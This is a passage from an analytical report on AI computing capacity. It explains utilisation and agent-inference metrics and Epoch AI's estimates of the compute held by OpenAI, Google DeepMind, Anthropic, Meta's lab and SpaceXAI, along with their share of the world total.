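SpaceX's reported trouble in linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres would help to explain a very low number. The two other sites were more than 16 kilometres away, according to Bug, and when all the chips had to train in lockstep, the newer ones had to wait for the older ones in Colossus 1. Serving Claude to customers needs far less coordination, because different groups of chips can answer different users. The same hardware could therefore work well for Anthropic's inference even if it was a poor training cluster for SpaceX.

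Mixing number formats can also cause a twofold error, because MFU is usually based on a chip's 16-bit peak and the H100e on its 8-bit peak. Multiplying a lab's H100e by 1,979 teraFLOP/s and then by a 16-bit MFU of 40% gives twice the true answer.

### Capacity for agent work

MFU is of little use for judging inference, and even less for judging AI agents, which write code or do other long tasks in many steps. An agent's context, all the text the model has to take into account, grows with every file it reads and every command it runs. The chips store intermediate results for that text in memory, in the key-value cache, so that they don't have to process it again at each step.

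In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) recorded 393 sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at the research firm SemiAnalysis and replayed them on different chips. In tests with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 tokens of output. Most of the input could come from the cache. With so little new text to process, memory often determines how many agents a chip can serve.

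Nvidia's B300 has 50% more fast memory than the B200, but in these tests eight B300s had room for nearly twice as much cache as eight B200s, about 43 million tokens against 22 million. This is because the model's parameters take up the same space on both, and the cache gets what is left. With 384 sessions running at once, 91% of the input was already in the B300s' fast memory. The figure for the B200s was only 73% with about half as many sessions, and much of the rest had to be fetched from slower memory.

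Software also greatly affects how much useful work chips do. In one test of a different model on GB200s, the system found only 29% of the input in its cache when 96% should have been there. Each chip kept its own part of the cache, and sessions were repeatedly sent to chips that did not hold their history. Those chips had to reprocess hundreds of thousands of tokens, though a monitor would have shown them as busy. Software updates can also bring sudden gains. In August 2026, an update to a widely used program for serving models moved Nvidia's B200 ahead of AMD's competing MI355X in work per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with no change to either chip.

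Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and speed, the links between chips, and support for low-precision numbers. On this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times that of one H200.

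By this index, the capacity of all AI chips ever sold to do agent work grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, Epoch AI reported. The 90% range for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1, according to a Russian summary of the research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, GB200, B300 and GB300, made up about half of peak capacity by mid-2026 but 73% of capacity for agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counted 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, which together already made up about 40% of the world's supply by peak speed.

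The index is calculated from specifications and ignores software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, GB300s reached about half the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the 4.6-fold growth would still be right and only the absolute capacity would be wrong. But newer and older chips may fall short by different amounts. In the AgentX tests, Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H200, also performed poorly on Kimi K3, partly because the model is so large and partly because few engineers were still tuning its software for them. The real gap between the generations on that model could be narrower or wider than eightfold.

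The advantage is much smaller on shorter requests. SemiAnalysis measured throughput on a one-trillion-parameter version of Kimi, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. When each user received 40 tokens a second, a B300 produced 2,181 tokens a second in total and an H200 produced 867, a ratio of 2.5. At 75 tokens a second per user, the ratio was 2.1. The H100e is therefore a fair guide to how the generations compare on chat-length requests.

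At the other extreme, Nvidia says its GB300 systems can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. The figure comes from AgentPerf, a benchmark the testing firm Artificial Analysis built from recorded coding sessions. Each simulated agent works through a session step by step, pausing where it would call a tool, while the testers raise the number of agents. In the version Nvidia cites, the score was the largest number of agents a system could serve while meeting set speed targets.

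A GB300 draws about 1.5 times as much server power as an H200, so Epoch AI's eightfold advantage per chip comes to about fivefold per megawatt. Nvidia's figure is nearly four times higher, even though AgentPerf uses much shorter contexts, averaging 27,000 tokens. The speed targets may be one reason, because a chip that only just meets a target can serve very few agents at that speed, and dividing by that small number gives a very large ratio. Nvidia also chose which result to advertise.

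Artificial Analysis now publishes the whole trade-off between total throughput and speed per agent, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Its per-megawatt figures include only the power that the chips and their memory draw during the test. They exclude the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, so multiplying them by a data centre's full power would overstate how many agents it could run.

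### One fleet through every stage

Suppose a lab has contracts for 4 million H100e. Every percentage in the table below is an assumption. The three steps from sold to powered together leave 72%, which is between Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Meta. The final 36% is a 16-bit MFU of 40% multiplied by the 90% of the time that the run is productive. The other percentages are only plausible guesses.

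| Stage | Assumed share kept | H100e remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted | – | 4,000,000 |
| Sold | 50% | 2,000,000 |
| Delivered | 90% | 1,800,000 |
| Installed | 88% | 1,584,000 |
| Powered | 91% | 1,441,000 |
| Available | 95% | 1,369,000 |
| Busy | 85% | 1,164,000 |
| Doing useful work | 36% | 419,000 |

The lab ends up with about a tenth of the capacity it signed for. If it used everything for training, the last line would amount to 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 90 days. Replacing the 36% with the 11% reported for xAI would reduce the last line to 128,000.

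The losses before the "available" stage are mostly delays. If deliveries stay on schedule, chips in crates this quarter will be running within one or two quarters. Losses from broken, idle and waiting chips continue, and the lab can reduce them only through better engineering or steadier demand. An outside estimate of 1.4 million available H100e would be correct for this lab but more than three times the useful total.

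The number of agents the lab could serve would also depend on which chips it had. The 1,164,000 busy H100e could be about 1.16 million H200s or about 460,000 GB300s. By Epoch AI's index, the GB300s could serve about 3.2 times as many agents as the H200s. If the GB300s reached only half of their modelled throughput, as in the Kimi K3 check, and the H200s reached all of theirs, the GB300s could serve about 1.6 times as many.

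## How a lab's compute is estimated from outside

Most frontier labs do not publish how many chips they use. They sometimes disclose how much electricity their data centres can draw, and reporters find out what they pay for cloud computing. Chipmakers' accounts contain some evidence of purchases by the labs' parent companies, and satellites can photograph the data centres. Epoch AI uses all of this evidence, relying on a different part of it for each lab.

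Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI gives most of them a range of plausible values. A computer picks a value at random from each range, calculates the lab's compute, and repeats the process many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The middle result becomes the central estimate, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results. The interval is therefore only as good as the ranges, and Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users* (2026), acknowledges that some of them involve guesswork. (Multiplying the middle values by hand can give an answer one or two percent away from the published one.)

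### Electrical power

OpenAI has given the clearest record of its electricity. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, set the company's computing capacity beside its revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* lists the capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025. To turn gigawatts into computing power, an estimator needs to know what each chip draws and how fast it is:

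H100e = IT power ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of everything else in the computer room. If all of OpenAI's chips had been H100s, the calculation would be:

1. The most common H100 server draws 1,275 watts for each GPU inside it.
2. Network switches and other computing equipment add about 14%, which makes 1,453 watts.
3. 1.9 billion watts ÷ 1,453 watts ≈ 1.3 million H100s, or 1.3 million H100e.

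The newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts on the same basis, so 1.9 gigawatts could run only about 909,000 of them. But each one counts as 2.53 H100e, so together they equal 2.3 million H100e. The same electricity can therefore power the equivalent of 1.3 million or 2.3 million H100s, depending on the chip generation.

Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It assumes the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, after allowing for the deployment lag. OpenAI reportedly rents on long contracts, so chips from earlier years stay in the fleet. It added 1.3 of its 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, as Nvidia was switching from Hopper chips such as the H100 to the faster Blackwell generation. The published totals imply that roughly two-thirds of the power added that year went to Blackwell chips. If chips took longer to reach OpenAI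 than Epoch AI thinks, more of the new ones were Hoppers and the true total is lower.

OpenAI also did not say whether its 1.9 gigawatts was IT power, which runs the computers, or facility power, which also includes cooling and losses in wiring and transformers. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7. If the 1.9 gigawatts was facility power, the computers had between 1.12 and 1.73 gigawatts.

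Epoch AI gives the IT reading a 90% chance of being right, because technology companies usually quote IT power and because the facility reading leads to a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because the total is that low only if the buildings are inefficient. Dividing 1.74 million by 1.7, for an inefficient building, gives about 1 million, but dividing it by 1.1, for an efficient one, gives 1.58 million, which would not be surprising. A statement from OpenAI on whether it measured IT or facility power would settle the matter and would mostly raise the low end of the interval. A breakdown of its chips by generation would remove much of the remaining doubt.

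Rounding matters more for the earlier years. A figure given to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts can be off by 0.05, which is less than 3% of 1.9 but 25% of 0.2. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart to try to recover more exact numbers, but OpenAI had apparently drawn the bars from the rounded figures. For the end of 2024, the method gives 384,000 H100e, with an interval of 276,000 to 485,000.

### Cloud spending

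A lab that rents its chips pays by the hour, so its bill is another route to the number of chips. There are 8,760 hours in a year:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The rate has to be the one on the date in question, because a fast-growing lab's total for the year understates what it was spending by December. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI worked from reports that the company had spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025:

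1. Spending that grew smoothly through both years would have reached a rate of about $4 billion a year when 2024 ended.
2. Growth was probably faster late in 2025, which means that spending was lower at the start of that year. The central estimate of the rate is $3.58 billion.
3. One H100e rented all year at $1.95 an hour costs about $17,100.
4. $3.58 billion ÷ $17,100 ≈ 209,000 H100e.

Dividing the plain 2024 total of $2.5 billion by the same price would have given only 146,000.

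The price is just as uncertain as the rate. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, but its bill may also have included storage and other services. Epoch AI assumes a price between $1.50 and $2.50 an hour, and its interval for the result is 145,000 to 298,000.

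Accounts published since then allow a better guess at the first of these inputs. Anthropic recorded $7.3 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and Tom's Hardware gives $2.33 billion for the first half. That leaves about $5 billion for the second half, more than twice as much. Extrapolating that growth back to the end of 2024 gives a rate of about $3.1 billion a year, enough to rent about 180,000 H100e at $1.95 an hour. This estimate is inside the interval but well below its middle.

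OpenAI's reported spending provides a separate check on the estimate from its power figures. From spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, only 6% below the power-based estimate. The interval is wide, at 1.14 to 2.41 million, so OpenAI's gigawatt figures could still refer to the power used by whole facilities, which would imply about 1.3 million H100e with a mid-range PUE.

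The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with an estimate of 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. OpenAI's compute therefore seems to have grown about 4.5-fold in 2025 based on power, but just over threefold based on spending. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly and for particular dates.

### Chip purchases and internal allocation

Neither power nor cloud bills are much help with Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which get most of their compute from their parent companies. Epoch AI instead estimates how many chips the parent has bought, removes those not yet running, and multiplies by the lab's share:

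lab's compute = chips the parent owns × share in operation × lab's share

Google's purchase figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database. The lab's share has two parts, one for Google's cloud business and one for the rest of Google.

1. Google owned about 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.73 million of its own TPUs at the end of 2025, or 4.98 million together.
2. About 69% was in operation, which leaves 3.42 million.
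3. The cloud business used half of that, and DeepMind's models took about 35% of the cloud half.
4. DeepMind took about 57% of the other half.
5. 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%.
6. 3.42 million × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100e.

The interval for DeepMind is 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e, the widest for any lab. Google's finance chief gave the fifty-fifty split but didn't say whether it referred to money, electricity or computing power. The 35% and the 57% are guesses, for which Epoch AI allows ranges of 20–60% and 40–80%. Moving both from the bottom to the top of their ranges, with everything else unchanged, raises the estimate for DeepMind from 1.03 million to 2.39 million H100e, which covers nearly the whole interval.

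The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Google third in selling AI to businesses, after Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using less than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers, so DeepMind's models probably used less than that out of the 1.6–2 million H100e in the cloud half of Google's compute. The DeepMind estimate therefore depends partly on the Anthropic estimate, which has its own problems.

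For the other half, the main evidence is "Alphabet-level activities", an item in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet. It consists mostly of shared AI research and came to $16.76 billion in 2025, compared with the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development that year. Google also pays less for computing than OpenAI, since it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI puts Google's cost at under $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the $16.76 billion went on compute at $1 an hour, it paid for about 960,000 H100e for the year. But the accounts don't show how much went on staff, and the item also includes legal and philanthropic costs.

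SemiAnalysis has estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. DeepMind's training belongs to the non-cloud half, so only 10% of Google's compute would be left for the Gemini app, search, advertising, maps and everything else. Google could resolve the conflict by publishing the percentage of its AI chips that DeepMind uses. If it were 46%, estimates of DeepMind's compute would still range from roughly 1.2 to 2.1 million H100e because of uncertainty about purchases and installation.

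The evidence for the end of 2024 is even weaker. Epoch AI starts with 1.36 million H100e owned, counts about 960,000 as running, and attributes 44% of those, or about 420,000, to DeepMind. It calls the 44% a fairly unprincipled guess, and its interval for DeepMind's total ranges from 214,000 to 775,000.

Meta's calculation has the same form, with an extra term for rented chips:

1. Meta owned about 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 0.46 million from AMD, or 2.31 million together.
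2. About 74% was running, which makes 1.72 million.
3. Meta Superintelligence Labs had about 52% of that, or 892,000.
4. Meta was also renting at a rate of about $1.06 billion a year. At $1.34 an hour that buys about 91,000 H100e, all of which Epoch AI assigns to the lab.
5. The total is about 1.0 million, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.64 million.

The 52% is the most important guess here, with a range of 33–80%. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs were used for recommendations, and SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to the lab.

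Meta said most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, but the lab could still have received more than half of the AI spending, because some of the core spending had nothing to do with AI. Suppose 70% of the budget went to AI and 51% to the core business. If the 30% not spent on AI all belonged to the core business, 21% of the budget would be left for recommendation systems. That is 30% of the AI spending, so the lab could have had the other 70%.

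Analysts can use a cloud provider's accounts to estimate how many chips a lab rents. Meta had signed a contract with CoreWeave worth about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had $2 billion in revenue and reported that only two customers had each provided more than 10% of it. Those were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the full rate, so most of the capacity was not yet running. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to Meta's other contracts and estimates a 25% chance that Meta had no rented chips running at the end of 2025.

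For the end of 2024, the model starts with 829,000 H100e owned by Meta, of which 562,000 were running, and assigns 45% of the running total to the lab. The result is 248,000 H100e, with an interval of 124,000 to 480,000. Meta had said it was building a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, so a figure much below 100,000 is unlikely. A yearly statement of how Meta divides its GPUs between the lab and recommendations would improve the estimate more than any other disclosure. If the lab's share were known to be 52%, the range for the chips Meta owns would shrink from 0.53–1.52 million to about 0.7–1.2 million.

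### Watching the buildings

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building has to remove. An analyst can count that equipment in a satellite picture and estimate how much heat it could handle. Permits for generators and electrical substations give another limit on how much power the site can use. The calculation then continues as it does for OpenAI:

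IT power ≤ number of cooling units × heat each can remove

A site with 60 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat could serve up to 120 megawatts of computers, enough for about 57,000 GB200s or 145,000 H100e. The real number would probably be lower, since operators install spare units and put up cooling equipment before all the chips arrive. The chips are not visible from above, so the analyst also has to find out which ones are inside. Dividing the site's power by the rating of the chip alone would roughly double the estimate, because a site's total draw is about twice the combined rating of its chips, according to Epoch AI.

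SpaceXAI is the easiest lab to observe, because most of its chips were in the two Colossus data centres and its owners have described them in detail. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI counts:

1. Colossus 1, with 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100e.
2. The first phase of Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB200s, or about 278,000 H100e.
3. Cloud rentals and smaller sites, with about 61,000 H100e.

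The central estimate is 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. Both make some allowance for a second phase at Colossus 2, which added 110,000 chips and was complete by about April 2026. Satellite evidence suggested that the site was still at its original size in January, so Epoch AI gives only a one-in-three chance that any of the new chips were running by New Year.

Six days after releasing the model, Epoch AI announced a lower figure of 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The first two items alone add up to 554,000, which is more than the bottom of that interval, so the interval must come from a different version of the calculation. The 3% difference is too small to matter for comparisons between labs.

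A disagreement about when Colossus 2 started running could matter much more. Epoch AI thinks the first phase was running by October 2025. Heffernan, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, writes in *SpaceX* that the site came online in January 2026. If no chips were working there before then, SpaceXAI had only about 340,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The January date may refer only to an official opening, and Epoch AI's reconstruction is more detailed. But the model includes the first phase as certain, so its narrow interval doesn't reflect this doubt.

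SpaceX's power disclosures do not show whether Colossus 2 was in use on 31 December 2025. The company reports the "nameplate compute draw" of its installed GPUs, which was 0.4 gigawatts in June 2025 according to Heffernan. That is close to the 0.35 gigawatts a complete Colossus 1 would need at Epoch AI's figures for power per chip. By 31 March 2026 SpaceX was reporting 1.0 gigawatts, while Colossus 1 and both phases of Colossus 2 come to about 0.83. Either more chips had arrived by then or SpaceX allows more power per chip than Epoch AI does. SpaceX has given no figure for 31 December, which would probably show whether Colossus 2 was in use.

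The estimate for the end of 2024 also depends on when the chips started running. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s running by September of that year and another 100,000 Hoppers by about February 2025. Epoch AI assumes that two-thirds of the second group were running at New Year, adds 34,000 H100e for rentals and other sites, and gets a total of 203,000.

### The conflicting evidence on Anthropic

The estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 starts from a memo to investors by OpenAI, its main competitor, which put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI considers this less reliable than OpenAI's figure for itself and uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, partly because the memo may have meant facility power.

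Nvidia's sales are a poor guide to Anthropic's chips, since the company also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Nvidia and Google chips turn out to deliver about the same computing power per megawatt, so the model needs only Trainium2's share:

1. Trainium2 takes about 52% of the power and delivers 754 H100e per megawatt.
2. Other chips take 48% and deliver about 977.
3. The whole fleet averages about 865 H100e per megawatt.
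4. 1,377 megawatts × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100e.

The interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million. An error in the Trainium2 share would make little difference, since raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the result only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. An error in the memo's 1.4 gigawatts would change the result proportionally.

Amazon's Project Rainier offers a check that does not depend on OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Amazon has another large site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, and at least one industry analyst says that site is also for Anthropic. If its chips are also Trainium2, the two sites together had about a million, the number Albergotti reported for Rainier.

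Rainier therefore implies a total of at least around half a million H100e, and 1.19 million is plausible because Anthropic was also renting many TPUs and Nvidia GPUs elsewhere. But Rainier is only a limited check on that estimate, because a total of 900,000 would fit the Indiana campus equally well and Epoch AI had already used Rainier to choose the 52% share.

Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than the memo does. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, whereas the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have expanded mostly towards the end of the year, that it may pay less for its chips, that its chips may need more power for the same work, or that the figures may cover different things.

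The prospectus can be used to test some of these estimates. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Subtracting that from the $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 leaves about $3.35 billion for the first quarter, an annual rate of $13.4 billion. The annual rate averaged about $10 billion in the second half of 2025, so at the start of 2026 it was somewhere between the two, perhaps $12 billion.

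Anthropic's spending rose late in the year, but so did OpenAI's. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, it had reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by the end of 2025. Anthropic's was about half that, so its late growth closes only a small part of the gap.

Lower chip prices could explain the rest of the gap. For both fleets to be as large as the power figures imply, OpenAI must have been paying about $1.60 per H100e-hour and Anthropic about $1.15. Customers were paying $1.30 to $1.60 for Nvidia chips on three-year contracts in August 2025, and at those prices Anthropic's $12 billion would have rented only about 0.86 to 1.05 million H100e. But it is plausible that Anthropic paid less, because it rents so many chips from Amazon and Google, which both design their own.

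The bills suggest that OpenAI's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic may be too high, even though OpenAI had an obvious reason to make its rival look small to investors. Overall, the evidence fits a total of around 1 million H100e slightly better than one well above 1.2 million. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing its power capacity and the share of each type of chip, but its prospectus contains neither, as Tom's Hardware noted.

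### The five estimates

| Lab | Method for the end of 2025 | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power, from its own disclosure | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Chip purchases and internal allocation | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Power, from OpenAI's memo | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Chip purchases and internal allocation | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
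| SpaceXAI | Observed sites and company statements | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank, and so are Anthropic and Meta's lab. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest. Epoch AI calls it almost certain, because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025, and both the memo and the cloud bills also put OpenAI ahead. Some errors would also shift both estimates in the same direction. For example, if OpenAI quoted facility power for both itself and Anthropic, both totals would fall and the order would stay the same.

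The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. Anthropic's compute appears to have grown 5.7-fold in 2025, faster than any other lab's, but its 2024 figure is estimated from spending and its 2025 figure from power. Spending gives lower estimates for Anthropic, so the change of method may have exaggerated the growth. Using spending for both dates gives about 180,000 H100e at the start of the year and 0.86 to 1.05 million at the end, or 4.8- to 5.8-fold growth.

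### Newer evidence

Epoch AI first released these models on 3 September 2026, and several later disclosures bear on them. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You compares Anthropic's growth with a threefold yearly increase at OpenAI. But it has become harder to estimate a lab's chips from its spending. Under the June terms of its SpaceX deal, Anthropic was due to pay $15 billion a year for what was probably about 530,000 H100e. That is about $3.20 per H100e-hour, at least twice the usual 2025 rate for a long contract.

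A rough conversion has to treat that deal separately. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year, including $15 billion on SpaceX capacity. The other $25 billion would rent about 1.8 to 2.5 million H100e at $1.15 to $1.60 an hour each. Adding the SpaceX chips gives 2.3 to 3.0 million, or about 1.9 to 2.5 times the central estimate for the end of 2025. The true figure is lower if Anthropic bought much of its other capacity at short notice and high prices.

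The newer evidence on Rainier is consistent with the older estimates. Heffernan cites an October figure of 910 megawatts for the Indiana campus, which corresponds to about 690,000 H100e if all the chips there are still Trainium2. Epoch AI had estimated 470,000 at the end of 2025 and an increase of around 200,000 in the first half of 2026, for a total of about 670,000.

SpaceX has expanded faster than Epoch AI expected. Heffernan reports that on 25 September Musk listed the chips at both Colossus sites by type, and they come to about 1.67 million H100e. Colossus 2 had 1.39 million of these, with another 220,000 GB300s due within a week. Those would have taken Colossus 2 to about 1.95 million H100e, past the 1.8 million Epoch AI had forecast for early 2027. These totals include chips SpaceX rents out, so SpaceXAI's own share is smaller.

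OpenAI's electrical power will also be harder to convert into an estimate of its computing power. Epoch AI could treat the company's 2025 fleet as all Nvidia because OpenAI's agreements to use other chips had not yet led to large deliveries. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to take 457 megawatts of AMD capacity from the cloud company TensorWave over six years, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. That is about a quarter of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's sales can't be used to estimate how much computing it will provide.

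## What share of the world's AI compute the labs use

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Both the labs' combined compute and the total running worldwide are uncertain.

### The world total

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales, which make up most of the total, by splitting the company's reported revenue from AI computing products among chip models and dividing each portion by that model's average price. It uses much the same method for Google's TPUs, starting from Broadcom's revenue, and relies on outside analysts for Huawei.

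Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China, while the model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If his figures are right, and each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e, the model undercounts by about 0.9 million H100e, or 4% of the world total. Corrections to the count have been about as large. In early 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, then cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a number, according to its *Changelog*. The Trainium2 cut removed about 0.7 million H100e.

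Several kinds of chip are missing from the count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and the institute has since added the Chinese company Cambricon. It leaves out:

- gaming GPUs, which some AI developers use, and chips for self-driving cars
- Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip
- the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI says are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's
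- Nvidia chips sold before 2022, Google's before 2023 and other companies' before 2024

These gaps make the world total too small and the labs' share too large. The count also includes chips that owners have retired, which has the opposite effect, but the effect is small because the total is growing so fast. Sales for 2022 and 2023 in Epoch AI's quarterly table add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all those chips, the world total would fall by only 8%.

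The deployment lag matters much more. Chipmakers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and about 12 million by the end of June. If chips take one quarter to start running, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year, but if they take two, only about 12 million were.

### The share under each lag

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 3.6 million H100e, which was 22% of the world's AI compute if the total was 16 million H100e, or 30% if it was 12 million. OpenAI alone had between 11% and 15%.

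Adding Google DeepMind and Meta's lab brings the total to about 6.15 million, or 38% of 16 million. Dividing the same 6.15 million by 12 million gives 51%, but that calculation is inconsistent. If chips everywhere take two quarters to start running, so do Google's and Meta's, and their labs had less compute than the central estimates say. The figures from Epoch AI allow a correction:

1. With a two-quarter lag, about 55% of Google's chips were running. 4.98 million × 55% × DeepMind's 46% ≈ 1.26 million H100e, down from 1.58 million.
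2. About 62% of Meta's chips were running. 2.31 million × 62% × the lab's 52%, plus 0.09 million rented, ≈ 0.84 million, down from 1.0 million.
3. With the other three labs unchanged, the total is 5.67 million, or 47% of 12 million.

| Deployment lag | World compute running (H100e) | OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | All five labs, no correction | All five labs, Google and Meta corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
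| One quarter | 16 million | 22% | 38% | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 30% | 51% | 47% |

A longer lag would also mean more Hoppers in OpenAI's fleet, which could cut another 0.3 million H100e from the estimate and lower the five labs' share to 45%. But these figures exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those could add up to 0.44 million H100e, which would raise the 47% to just over half, so the evidence supports little more than saying that the share is probably less than half.

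The 6.15 million also needs some care, because adding up five medians does not give the median of the total. Suppose two labs could each have 1, 2 or 6 million H100e, with equal odds. Each median is 2 million, so the medians add up to 4 million. But the median of the nine equally likely totals is 7 million, because at least one lab has 6 million in five of them. The estimates for DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's lab are also skewed toward high values, though far less. Fitting a smooth skewed curve to most of the published intervals gives an average total of about 6.3 million, only 2% higher.

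Adding up the ends of the intervals is a worse mistake, because the five estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low at once. It gives a total of 4.3 to 8.9 million H100e, or 27–56% of 16 million. If the errors were independent, the 90% interval for the total would be roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million, or 33–47%. The true interval is somewhat wider, because an error in the lag would affect several labs together. An error in Google's purchases would barely change the share, because Google's chips are in both the numerator and the denominator. If Google had a million more H100e than estimated, the share would rise by less than half a percentage point.

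### What uses the rest

With a one-quarter lag, nearly 10 million H100e were running outside the five labs. Of these, Google used about 1.8 million, excluding DeepMind but including Google's cloud customers. Meta's recommendation systems used about 0.8 million, and Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models used up to 0.44 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, which would be about 1.6 million.

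That leaves at least 5 million H100e, almost a third of the world total. Epoch AI does not break this down but suggests it goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and work on images, video, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own large models, on an unknown scale. If chips take two quarters to be installed, the same subtraction leaves only about 2.5 million H100e, so some of the 5 million may have been chips still waiting for installation.

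### How long the labs can outgrow the industry

The labs' share has been rising. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The five labs' combined compute grew about 4.2-fold that year. Their share of the compute in all chips sold, whether or not the chips are running, rose from about 22% to 31%, although the 2024 estimates are weak. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year.

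A share cannot pass 100%, so this has to stop at some point. The time left depends on the gap between the two growth rates:

share after t years = share now × (labs' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^t

In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. At the same growth rates, all five labs, starting from 38%, would need the entire world stock in about 3.4 years, or by spring 2029.

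In practice, labs would reach the limit sooner, because other customers hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts and Meta is unlikely to give up the chips it uses to choose advertisements. A lab can sometimes buy out another user, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, but the price may be high.

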